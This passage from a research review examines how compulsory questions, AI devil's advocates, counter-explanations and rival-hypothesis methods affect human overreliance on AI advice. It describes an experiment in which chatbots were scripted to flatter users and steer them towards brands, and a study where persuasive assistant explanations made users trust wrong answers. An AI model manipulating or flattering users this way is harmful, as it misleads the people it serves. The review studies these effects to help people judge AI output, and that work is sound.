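Evidence on compulsory questions is thinner than later papers suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues as having shown that people overrely less when they must consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but the designs reported from that experiment varied only the point at which people saw the AI's answer. Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment tested compulsory questions more directly, by asking people about plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now produce before they start work. A mistake in a plan carries through to everything that follows, so a plan is a natural place for a check.

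In July and August 2025, the researchers recruited 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific and gave each of them five writing tasks. Every task came with source material, such as 971 words of reviews of a productivity app. Participants clicked a button to get a plan and a draft based on it, which GPT-4o had written in advance so that everyone saw the same text. Two of the five plans were sound, including a short warm-up. Each of the others had one deliberate error:

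- The plan for analysing the app reviews contained a step that was wrong.
- The plan for tidying up a city council's minutes lacked a step that it needed.
- The plan for summarising a news article had steps that were irrelevant to the job.

The draft followed the plan, including its error. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked the feedback by hand against the planted errors and counted it as overreliance when someone accepted flawed work.

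Forty-five people answered assumption questions. They picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. They had to do this for at least one step and on average did it for several. Fifty people answered what-if questions. They chose the most critical step and then said what would happen if it changed or failed. Another 59 answered both kinds, and 60 only clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers, so any response let people continue to the next screen.

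Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions, a significant difference (p = .008). The reported effect size (Cramér's V = 0.19) corresponds to a gap of at most 19 percentage points. It also implies that the test treated 285 judgements, three from each of 95 people, as independent. People who miss one error are likely to miss others, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

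Neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but that conclusion requires a difference from the no-question group. The experiment may have been too small to find one. Even if every judgement were independent, a gap of less than about 11 points between the assumption group and the no-question group would not have reached significance. Assumption questions might therefore help somewhat, and what-if questions might do some harm, but the experiment doesn't establish either effect. Participants rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

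### An adjusted model that runs backwards

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, differences between tasks, and people's thinking styles and experience with AI. This analysis should be more trustworthy than the raw results, and its results for accuracy are in the opposite order. Accuracy is the share of cases in which people correctly judged whether a plan had an error.

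| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model | Accuracy if the model counted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The paper's appendix codes the outcome as 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise. On that definition, assumption questions cut the odds of a correct judgement by more than half compared with asking no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). Yet the same appendix describes the 33% as a lower chance of making a mistake, and the main text describes the model as consistent with the raw results.

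The coding was most likely reversed, so that 1 stood for a mistake. The four groups come out in exactly the opposite order, and so do the tasks. Raw accuracy was lower on the plans with planted errors, but the model's estimated chance of a correct answer is higher for those plans. In the model, people who score high on open-minded thinking are also less accurate, which would be surprising. Reversed coding would explain all of these results. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention a reversal, so this is an inference from the pattern.

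Correcting the coding would still not settle whether assumption questions beat no questions. The appendix gives p = .33 for that comparison after adjusting for multiple tests, but a strict correction for all six pairs of groups would raise .002 only to about .013. Either .33 or .002 must be wrong, or they describe different things. Until someone resolves this, the raw comparison between the two kinds of question is the safest result to use.

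### A warning with and without a reply

The assumption and what-if questions differ in content, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of making a question compulsory. Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect in August 2026, in a preregistered experiment with 150 people. They built AI Watchdog, a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations. When it detects a manipulative tactic, such as excessive flattery or a push towards one brand, an animated dog warns the user.

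Participants had two conversations with a chatbot, one to plan a trip and one to research a presentation for work, and the researchers scripted manipulative tactics into both. One group had no help. The others either received a briefing on the tactics beforehand or got warnings as the tactics appeared, and half of each group had to respond before continuing. Both versions of the warning asked people to reflect, so they differed only in whether a reply was compulsory.

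People followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations without help and 53.7% with a warning alone (p = .004). The group that got the same warning and had to write a reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without help (p = .147) or with the warning alone (p = .194). The briefings did not significantly reduce the rate, with or without a required response. With about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that requiring a reply weakened the warning, but it gives no reason to require one.

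People's resistance also didn't depend on spotting the manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, in any condition. The warning lowered compliance without making people flag more or report more awareness afterwards. People flagged chatbot flattery least of all the tactics (4.0% of the time) and went along with it most (77.0%). Any remedy that depends on people explaining in writing what is wrong with an answer will miss cases like these, because people have nothing to write down.

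Compliance in this experiment doesn't necessarily show overreliance, since a hotel that a chatbot pushes too hard may still be a good one. The conversations also varied because the chatbot generated them live, and human coders found that they didn't always contain the intended tactic. Most forcing experiments, by contrast, use single judgements rather than conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much less often when they came at a quieter moment than when they interrupted another task. A reply box makes the interruption longer.

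### What the better questions pointed at

A question can help only if it directs people to the error. The errors Ghosh and colleagues planted put the what-if questions at a disadvantage, because those questions began by asking for the most critical step of the plan. In the council-minutes task the error was a missing step, which nobody could choose, and in the news task it was a set of irrelevant steps, which few people would call critical. Only the wrong step in the app-review task was a likely choice. In the other two tasks, someone who answers carefully examines a sound part of the plan.

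Assumption questions can expose more of these errors because people have to compare a step with the task to say what it assumes, and they may find that it depends on something the plan never provides. In separate think-aloud interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumption question led this person back to a step that relied on information missing from the source material. The what-if questions also made some people reread the plan, but they tended to consider whether its logic seemed reasonable rather than trace what a change would lead to. Ghosh and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare kinds of error, so the mismatch between questions and errors is a plausible but untested explanation.

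The assumption questions had another advantage that has little to do with forcing. GPT-4o wrote their multiple-choice options, with instructions to spell out the assumptions behind each step and add one distractor, so people in that group received a list of the plan's likely weak points. The what-if questions used a fixed template and gave no new information. Questions could also have provided hints in an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, in which an AI that phrased its assessments as questions helped people judge better than either no feedback or a causal explanation. In both cases, the hints may account for most of the benefit.

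The parcel engineer could use both kinds of question. When asked what assumption the tool's summary depends on, the engineer might answer that a bright patch over the label means the creases caused the failure. An intervention test could check that specific claim, for instance by flattening the labels in a few pictures and running the model again. When asked what would happen if the model stopped responding to creases, the engineer would probably predict that the failures would stop, which restates the same mistaken belief. This what-if question resembles an intervention test, but the engineer imagines the result, so the result can't contradict what the engineer already thinks.

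Ghosh and colleagues chose what-if questions to exercise hypothesis testing, one of the critical thinking skills in a framework by the psychologist Diane Halpern. Participants considered what would follow if a step failed, but they did not have to propose a different plan or a different reason for a flaw. The poor results for what-if questions are therefore not evidence against asking for rival hypotheses.

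A better test of compulsion would have one group read the model-written list of assumptions and give another group the same list as a question they have to answer. The closest comparison so far is the paired warnings in AI Watchdog, where requiring an answer brought no measurable benefit.

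## Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to make the strongest case it can against the answer a person or group currently prefers. Compulsory questions leave people to find the weak point in an answer themselves, whereas a devil's advocate proposes one, and the people who hold the answer must respond to the objection or change their minds. If the parcel engineer has settled on creased labels as the explanation, the devil's advocate might claim that the model also sorts plenty of parcels with creased labels correctly. The engineer would have to go back to the records to answer that.

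A devil's advocate is a cognitive forcing function only if people must respond to its objection before they can accept the favoured answer. In most of the experiments below, people could skim the objection and then confirm or change their decision without responding to it.

Researchers have tried three kinds of devil's advocate. The oldest is a group member who objects to what the rest have agreed on. More recently, researchers have built AIs that argue against the user's own answer, and AIs that argue against another AI's recommendation or explanation.

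### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups assign a devil's advocate to prevent groupthink, in which members agree quickly because they want to agree. Much of the evidence comes from management research, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on the technique. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the older literature as showing that an assigned objector can make groups re-examine their views more often and reach better decisions.

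Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that role-played dissent was weaker than sincere dissent. Chiang and colleagues explain this by saying that people argue less persuasively for a position they don't hold. The role can also be unpleasant, because the objector may worry about losing the group's acceptance.

A further advantage of sincere dissent is that it is itself evidence about what caused a failure. Suppose a colleague has looked at the same photographs as the engineer and doubts that the labels are to blame. That doubt is more likely to arise if the label explanation is wrong than if it is right, so its likelihood ratio (how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another) is above 1. The engineer should count the doubt against the explanation even before hearing the colleague's reasons. An assigned objector would have objected either way, so the likelihood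 ratio of the bare objection is 1, and the engineer can learn only from its content.

### An AI that argues against the user

In an experiment by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, 140 people recruited through Prolific sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They chose a category, saw the AI's help, and chose again. In a pilot, people were right about 80% of the time on these items. Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90% of the items and others with one that was right on 65%, and the researchers told them which. The AI had one of three roles:

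- The recommender gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyzer highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without recommending either. This is close to evaluative AI.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's own answer, and marked one other category to explore.

The highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word pushed a classifier towards or away from a category. The devil's advocate objected to every first answer, including those that matched the AI's own prediction.

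| Measure | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with the recommender than with the analyzer (p < .001) or devil's advocate (p < .05) | Higher with the analyzer than with the devil's advocate (p < .001) |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyzer (p < .01) | Lower with the analyzer (p < .001) and devil's advocate (p < .05) than with the recommender |
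| Underreliance | Higher with the analyzer (p < .01) and devil's advocate (p < .001) than with the recommender | Higher with the devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently lowers overreliance and raises underreliance. Their evidence for the rise in underreliance is firmer. With the more accurate AI, which was wrong on only two of the 20 items, each role's overreliance figure rests on about 47 decisions. Their overreliance measure is also broader than the usual one, because it counts every wrong final answer on an item the AI got wrong, even if the participant chose a different wrong category from the AI's.

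The rise in underreliance follows from the design. If participants' initial answers were right on about 80% of the items, as in the pilot, then about 16 of the 20 objections were to correct answers. When the participant and the AI were both right, the recommender would have confirmed the answer, but the devil's advocate hid their agreement and showed only the words that counted against the answer.

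The comparison with the analyzer is the most useful for judging the objection itself, because neither role showed participants the AI's answer. With the less accurate AI, people made better final decisions when they saw evidence on every option than when they saw an attack on their own choice. Ma and colleagues also broke the results down by who had been right at the start. With the less accurate AI, the devil's advocate seemed to do better than the recommender when the participant and the AI had both been wrong, as in the engineer's case with the creased labels, but the groups were too small for a statistical test.

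Participants were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. Ma and colleagues still suggest it for high-risk decisions where overreliance is the main worry.

### Counter-explanations when trust is high

An objector that challenges every answer will mostly challenge correct ones if the person is usually right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested objecting only when people seemed likely to accept an answer too readily. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

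In one task, participants with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options and got 67% right unaided. In the other, medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients and got 74% right unaided. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right on 71% of the questions. In a second version of the science task, it was right on 64% and overstated its confidence. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

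The researchers' remedy was a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote these in advance. The objections were mild. In one, for instance, the AI kept its diagnosis of bronchitis but added that something else was possible. One group never saw counter-explanations, another always did, and participants in a third saw them only when their last trust rating was above 8. Each group had 30 people in each version of the science task and 20 doctors in the diagnosis task.

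At moments of high trust, the third group's overreliance was 10 to 23% lower than among people who saw no counter-explanations, and their final accuracy was 8 to 20% higher. Both differences were significant in all three settings. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19 to 36%, so any increase in rejected right answers was smaller than the decrease in accepted wrong ones. This is a better tradeoff than Ma and colleagues found. In this study, the AI's recommendation stayed on the screen and the objection was hedged, so participants had less reason to abandon a good answer.

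Showing counter-explanations all the time worked less well, and with the overconfident AI, people at moments of high trust did worse than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people look less closely at objections that always appear. In a separate experiment on the science task, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced inappropriate reliance. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from the interruption, although the researchers did not directly compare them with the pause.

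Another version of the experiment used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was above 8, people accepted 56.4% of the model's wrong answers if they saw no counter-explanations and 42.4% if they did.

Several features of the design make these gains hard to transfer. The researchers analysed only the questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who already agree with an AI almost always keep their answer. This excludes cases such as an engineer who already suspects the labels and then reads a summary that attributes the problem to them. The comparison at high trust is also not fully random, because an objection can change how much people trust the AI and therefore which later answers count as high-trust. The gains were smaller across all questions on which people and the AI disagreed.

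The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every question. The researchers tried instead to infer trust from each session's history, using signals such as the AI's recent accuracy. None of their five methods had an F1 score above 0.5 (1 is perfect) for detecting moments of high or low trust.

### Language models in group discussions

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid the weaknesses of human role-players, because it can argue any side and has no standing in the group to lose. They had earlier found that groups overrely on AI more than individuals do. They recruited 350 people in 120 groups that each started with three members, and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw a risk model's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and then voted.

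In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate, and the researchers told participants about its role. These conditions differed in whether it argued against the group's initial majority or the risk model, and in whether it posted three short critiques at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone argued for the position it opposed.

Only the objector that argued against the risk model throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly (p = .047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points. The researchers compared four objectors with a control group on three measures, so one result just under .05 is weak evidence. They found no matching fall in overreliance on the model's wrong predictions. Groups given three opening critiques of the model were slightly more likely to follow it when it was right,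 although this result was not quite significant (p = .062). Perhaps some people trusted a recommendation more after seeing the case against it fail.

The groups with the most successful objector also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a team that chose its methods by how members felt about them would probably have dropped this kind of objector.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, measured how people felt, not how well they decided. They put 48 Korean adults into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus the seniors appeared to control. The groups discussed a promotion and a choice of business partner, once with and once without a GPT-4o devil's advocate that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. With the devil's advocate, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55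 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, did not change significantly.

One junior said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found them a useful trigger at first but later "kind of tended to ignore it". The senior's remark fits the poor results of permanent counter-explanations, though it comes from only one person.

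The same team then tested whether the AI could voice a junior member's real dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covered 96 people in 24 groups, who held similar discussions. In one condition, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own, so the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior. Juniors took part more in this second condition but felt less safe and less satisfied.

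Sincere dissent is informative because it shows that someone believes the objection. The design removes that signal, since a senior who knows that the AI produces objections automatically has little reason to think that anyone in the room believes them. Lee and colleagues warn that such systems may lead people to discount human dissent, although their experiment did not measure how much weight the seniors gave each message.

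A group can also fail because nobody mentions the fact that matters. The depot manager may know about the new camera but not mention it in a meeting that opens with heat maps. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this problem by asking 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts that each could see favoured a different candidate, so groups could find the best one only by pooling what they knew.

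In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or play devil's advocate when people agreed quickly without exploring the alternatives. These groups unanimously chose the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups left alone. Accuracy was no different whether GPT-5 addressed the whole group or each member privately, but when it addressed the whole group, members revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. The gain in accuracy over groups left alone is the largest among the group experiments, but it is unclear how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because nearly all participants also received summaries and many received prompts to speak.

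### Challenging an explanation instead of restating it

Many tools now use a language model to turn the output of an interpretability method into readable prose. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* that this makes explanations more plausible without making them more accurate. They cite a loan-approval study of 306 people in which a conversational assistant's persuasive explanations led users to trust the AI even when it was wrong. They propose that the language model should challenge the explanation instead, and they list seven kinds of prompt for this, including prompts to point out where two explanation methods disagree about which input mattered most and to describe a method's assumptions and when they fail.

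Suh and colleagues did not test any of this on users, and they say in their position paper that the prompts still need empirical evaluation. The nearest evidence comes from a study in which a language model defended an AI's predictions instead of attacking them. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a justification of an AI's prediction for each feature of a case, such as a person's education or a defendant's criminal charge. People who saw these justifications, one at a time or all at once, decided no more accurately than people who saw only the prediction. Li and colleagues then used data on how people had reacted to earlier justifications to choose which ones to show. With this selection, people were more accurate, overrelied less and read fewer justifications. These results support Suh and colleagues' complaint about fluent restatement, but they do not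 show whether an attack would work better.

Another problem is that one of the proposed prompts asks the language model to tell users how a small change to an input would alter the prediction, such as that reducing a feature by 10% would flip the decision. Only an intervention test can establish that. A language model that has seen only the heat maps would have to guess, and the engineer might mistake a well-written guess for a result. The objection would be far more useful if the tool ran the test before reporting it.

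### A fluent case against a right answer

Chiang and colleagues describe a language model as able to present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but in their experiment the prompt determined which side it took. It would have argued the other side if the risk model had made the opposite prediction, so its dissent was no more sincere than a human role-player's. An AI objector is best understood as a role-player, but unlike a human one, it can argue well without conviction and has no friendships to risk.

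A language model playing devil's advocate can mislead people. Someone arguing for a position they don't hold may sound half-hearted, which is a clue to how much weight the argument deserves, but a language model's arguments give no such clue. For Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, GPT-4o wrote reasons for and against every option, right or wrong, on every question. People who judge an objection by how well it reads will therefore be swayed about as often when they are right as when they are wrong.

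It is unclear how much harm this does, because none of these experiments varied how persuasive the objections to people's correct answers were. Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate increased underreliance just by highlighting words. Prose could do more harm, although the hedged prose in the trust experiments did not have that effect overall.

Suppose the engineer has correctly blamed the new camera, and an objector replies that the heat maps are brightest over the labels and that many of the failed parcels have creased labels. Both statements are true, but together they make a good case for the wrong cause. Brightening a few photographs would show whether the camera is to blame. An objection does little harm if the person can test it easily. Asking engineers to list their own alternatives is a separate remedy, but it depends on the same kind of test.

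A designer could also make the objection itself informative by having the AI object only when it has some reason to disagree. The version of the trust experiment that used a real language model came close to this. The model answered each question ten times, with reasoning, and its most common answer became the recommendation. At moments of high trust, the person saw the reasoning behind the other answer, but only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached it. An objection therefore showed that the model's answers had varied, and a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers vary. The objection's likelihood ratio was probably above 1, as with a colleague's sincere doubt. The weakness is that ten attempts by one model can all make the same mistake. If all ten attributed the problem to the creased labels, the engineer would see no objection.

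## Listing and testing rival hypotheses

A devil's advocate brings its own objection, so the people who hold the favoured answer never have to think of another cause. Other remedies leave that job to them. Suppose the parcel company adds a box about rival hypotheses to its failure reports, and engineers can't close a report until they have filled it in. The box could ask for any of three things:

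- the name of another cause that would also make the model flag sound parcels
- the evidence for that cause and against the favourite
- the result of a test that should come out one way if the favourite is right and another way if the rival is

Advice to "consider alternatives" usually doesn't distinguish between naming a rival hypothesis, looking for evidence of it, and testing it, although these take very different amounts of work. The engineer can write "could be the lighting" in five seconds and go back to the labels. Looking through the failed photographs and noting that some are dark takes longer, but the engineer can still decide that the labels explain the failures better. If the engineer brightens twenty photographs and runs the model again, the result is much harder to ignore.

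### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio that makes a colleague's sincere doubt informative can be calculated for any observation E that might separate two hypotheses, H1 and H2:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2),

where P(E | H1) is the probability of observing E if H1 is true. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds of H1 over H2 after seeing E = odds before × likelihood ratio.

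Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that creased labels cause the failures and gives the new camera the other 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. The heat maps are then brightest over the labels. If creases cause the failures, bright labels are very likely, say 0.9. But a label has the most print and the sharpest edges of anything on a parcel, so the tool might highlight it in nearly every photograph, whatever the cause. If the probability of bright labels is also 0.9 when the camera is the cause, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the maps are not evidence for either cause over the other.

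The engineer brightens twenty of the failed photographs, and the model sorts most of them correctly. Brightening shouldn't help if the creases cause the failures, so the probability of this result might be 0.05 under H1. Under H2 it might be 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.8, or 1/16, so the odds of H1 against H2 fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4.

These probabilities are invented, but they show how a sensible person can go wrong. An engineer who only asks whether the heat maps fit the label explanation considers only the 0.9 and is impressed. To get the other number, the engineer needs a rival specific enough to predict whether the labels will be bright or dark, and "something else" doesn't predict either. This is the best reason to require people to name a rival, even one they think unlikely.

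A ratio of 1 applies only to the two hypotheses being compared, so bright labels could still count against a third cause, such as a stain on the conveyor belt that appears in the corner of every picture.

### Writing reasons against one's own answer

Psychologists studied how contrary evidence affects confidence long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look for reasons to justify the answer they have already chosen. They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on about 70% of the answers they consider 70% likely to be right. In earlier studies, people were right on only about 75% of the answers they rated 90% likely and about 80% of those they were certain of.

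In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of ten questions, they chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. Their calibration was markedly better when they listed reasons first, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated 90% or higher.

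In the second experiment, after choosing an answer, 66 people wrote the best reason supporting it, 66 wrote the best reason against it, and 68 wrote one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer improved calibration significantly. Supporting reasons made no difference, presumably because people already think of them unprompted. So an engineer who has to justify a diagnosis is doing little more than usual.

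People who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason improved slightly, but not significantly, which surprised the researchers. Their contrary reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. Another 44 people wrote their reasons before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve either. A form with a column for pros and a column for cons may therefore work less well than one that asks only for cons. People also found contrary reasons hard to produce. Of the 66 who had to write one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the result held with them included.

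These effects were more on confidence than on choice, since the share of correct answers rose only slightly. Someone whose confidence in a wrong answer drops from 90% to 70% will usually still give it, so lower confidence helps an engineer mainly if it leads to a test. The first experiment also suggests that people didn't weigh the contrary reasons they wrote. Their confidence rose with the strength they assigned to the first reason for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but it had no relation to the strength of the first reason for the rejected one (0.00). Koriat and colleagues think that having to list contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still judge each case by the reasons for their chosen answer.

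*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) similarly attributes several biases in social judgement to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Its two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Koriat and colleagues describe the same pattern in research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. Having people write a short explanation of how a different outcome could have come about greatly reduced the bias, while telling them to work harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it.

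The evidence from professionals is mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against an anchor value reduced its influence on experts' estimates in a real-world setting. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers predicting the outcomes of their cases wrote reasons why they might not achieve their goals, but their calibration didn't improve. The lawyers were forecasting their own success, so they may have treated these reasons as obstacles they would overcome. That is a guess, but an engineer with a fix ready for release might treat a rival cause the same way.

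### How many rivals to ask for

Listing one contrary reason may help, but experiments on hindsight bias suggest that long lists can make things worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave undergraduates an account of a war in Nepal between the British and the Gurkhas. Most of them also read which side had won, and listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated how probable the outcome had been. The table gives the average probability for the side that won. In the rows without an outcome, it is the average for whichever side the participants rated, and the figures for the first experiment are 100% minus the probability that participants gave to the other side.

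| What participants received and wrote | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome, no list | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome, no list | not tested | 58% |
| Outcome, two thoughts about alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Outcome, ten thoughts about alternatives | 76% | 68% |

The people who had listed the most ways for the war to go differently thought its actual outcome the most likely. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. People who had to list ten thoughts rated its difficulty 6 out of 7, and few of them managed all ten. Those who had to list two rated it 3. The first group seem to have concluded that if alternatives were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. The harder participants found the task, the more probable they thought the real outcome (correlation 0.78).

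*Debiasing the hindsight bias* adds support for this explanation. Participants listed either four or twelve thoughts about how a college football game or the 2000 presidential election in the United States might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed when participants blamed the difficulty of listing thoughts on their own lack of knowledge. Frowning can also increase the bias. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives rated the known outcome as more likely.

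Short lists helped less than is sometimes claimed. In the second war experiment, people who listed two alternatives rated the outcome at 54%, not significantly different from the 58% given by people who listed none. With about 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but the evidence that ten alternatives hurt is much better than the evidence that two help. These studies measured how inevitable an event seemed, and none checked whether people found its true cause.

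Even so, they suggest what to avoid in a failure report. An engineer who must list ten other causes will probably run out after three or four, and may take that as a sign that the labels really are to blame, when in fact nobody had mentioned the new camera. Asking for only one or two rivals avoids this problem. For engineers who can't think of any, the instructions can explain that this reflects what they know and suggest asking someone else, such as the depot manager.

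These experiments don't show whether one rival works better than two or three. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people benefited from listing "all possible" reasons, but they had no quota and wrote about three per question. It therefore seems safe to invite more rivals as long as the extra ones are optional. The likelihood ratio is another reason for a short list, since one rival that predicts something the engineer can check is more useful than five that don't.

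### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have made listing rival hypotheses a formal procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the American analyst Richards Heuer developed. Handbooks from the US government and the UK Ministry of Defence include it. The trials of ACH don't support the claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a description of the method, that this eight-step procedure is a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

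An analyst using ACH draws a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the pieces of evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst can remove evidence that doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, which is roughly like discarding evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. But the analyst scores each hypothesis by adding up only its negative ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher under ACH because its total is −1 and A's is −2, even though four of the five pieces of evidence are highly consistent with A.

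*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the fullest trial. Fifty UK intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, took part during their regular training. A random half received half a day of instruction in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. All of them judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had each tribe's share of the population, twelve clues about the man, and the percentage of each tribe that each clue described.

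Because the researchers supplied all the probabilities, the correct answer can be calculated using likelihood ratios. The two leading candidates are the Conda, with 30% of the population, and the Dengo, with 45%. The man is under 40, as are 90% of both tribes, so his age leaves the odds between them unchanged. He speaks Zimban, as do 75% of the Conda and 25% of the Dengo, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of Conda. The combined ratio for all twelve clues is 2.25. The starting odds of Conda over Dengo are 30/45, or 2/3, so the final odds are 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.5. With the other tribes included, Conda has a probability of 46% and Dengo 31%.

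| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Considered how well the clues separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

Analysts trained in ACH paid more attention to which clues were useful, as ACH is meant to encourage, but they were no better at finding the right tribe. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. The trained analysts were also far less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population, which ACH doesn't require. The Acanda are the most probable tribe on the clues alone, at 36% to the Conda's 33%, but they make up only 5% of the population. An analyst who handled every clue perfectly but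 ignored the population shares would therefore have wrongly chosen the rarest tribe.

The same analysts also estimated probabilities, and Mandel and colleagues found that the group without ACH was a little more accurate. Its estimates were also more coherent, meaning they came closer to obeying rules such as adding up to 100%. Correcting the incoherent estimates and averaging across analysts together cut the average error by 61%. Collecting several people's independent estimates of a cause may therefore be more useful than taking one person through a longer procedure.

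Defenders of ACH can fairly object that most of the analysts didn't follow it. The scoring rule requires relying on inconsistent evidence alone, which only 5 of the 25 did, while 19 used both consistent and inconsistent evidence. But if trained analysts abandon the method straight after the course, it will probably work no better in daily use, and following the rule more closely would have meant discarding more of the useful evidence.

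Smaller trials show similar problems. In a 2008 study of 24 people that Dhami and colleagues review, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports that participants favoured evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH, so there was little bias for it to correct, and that participants didn't apply the method properly.

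The tribe task gave analysts every hypothesis at the start, so it tested how they weighed rivals, not whether they could think of them. The parcel engineer has to think of the rival hypothesis, "the camera changed", and would hardly need a matrix once it was listed.

### Second diagnoses in medicine

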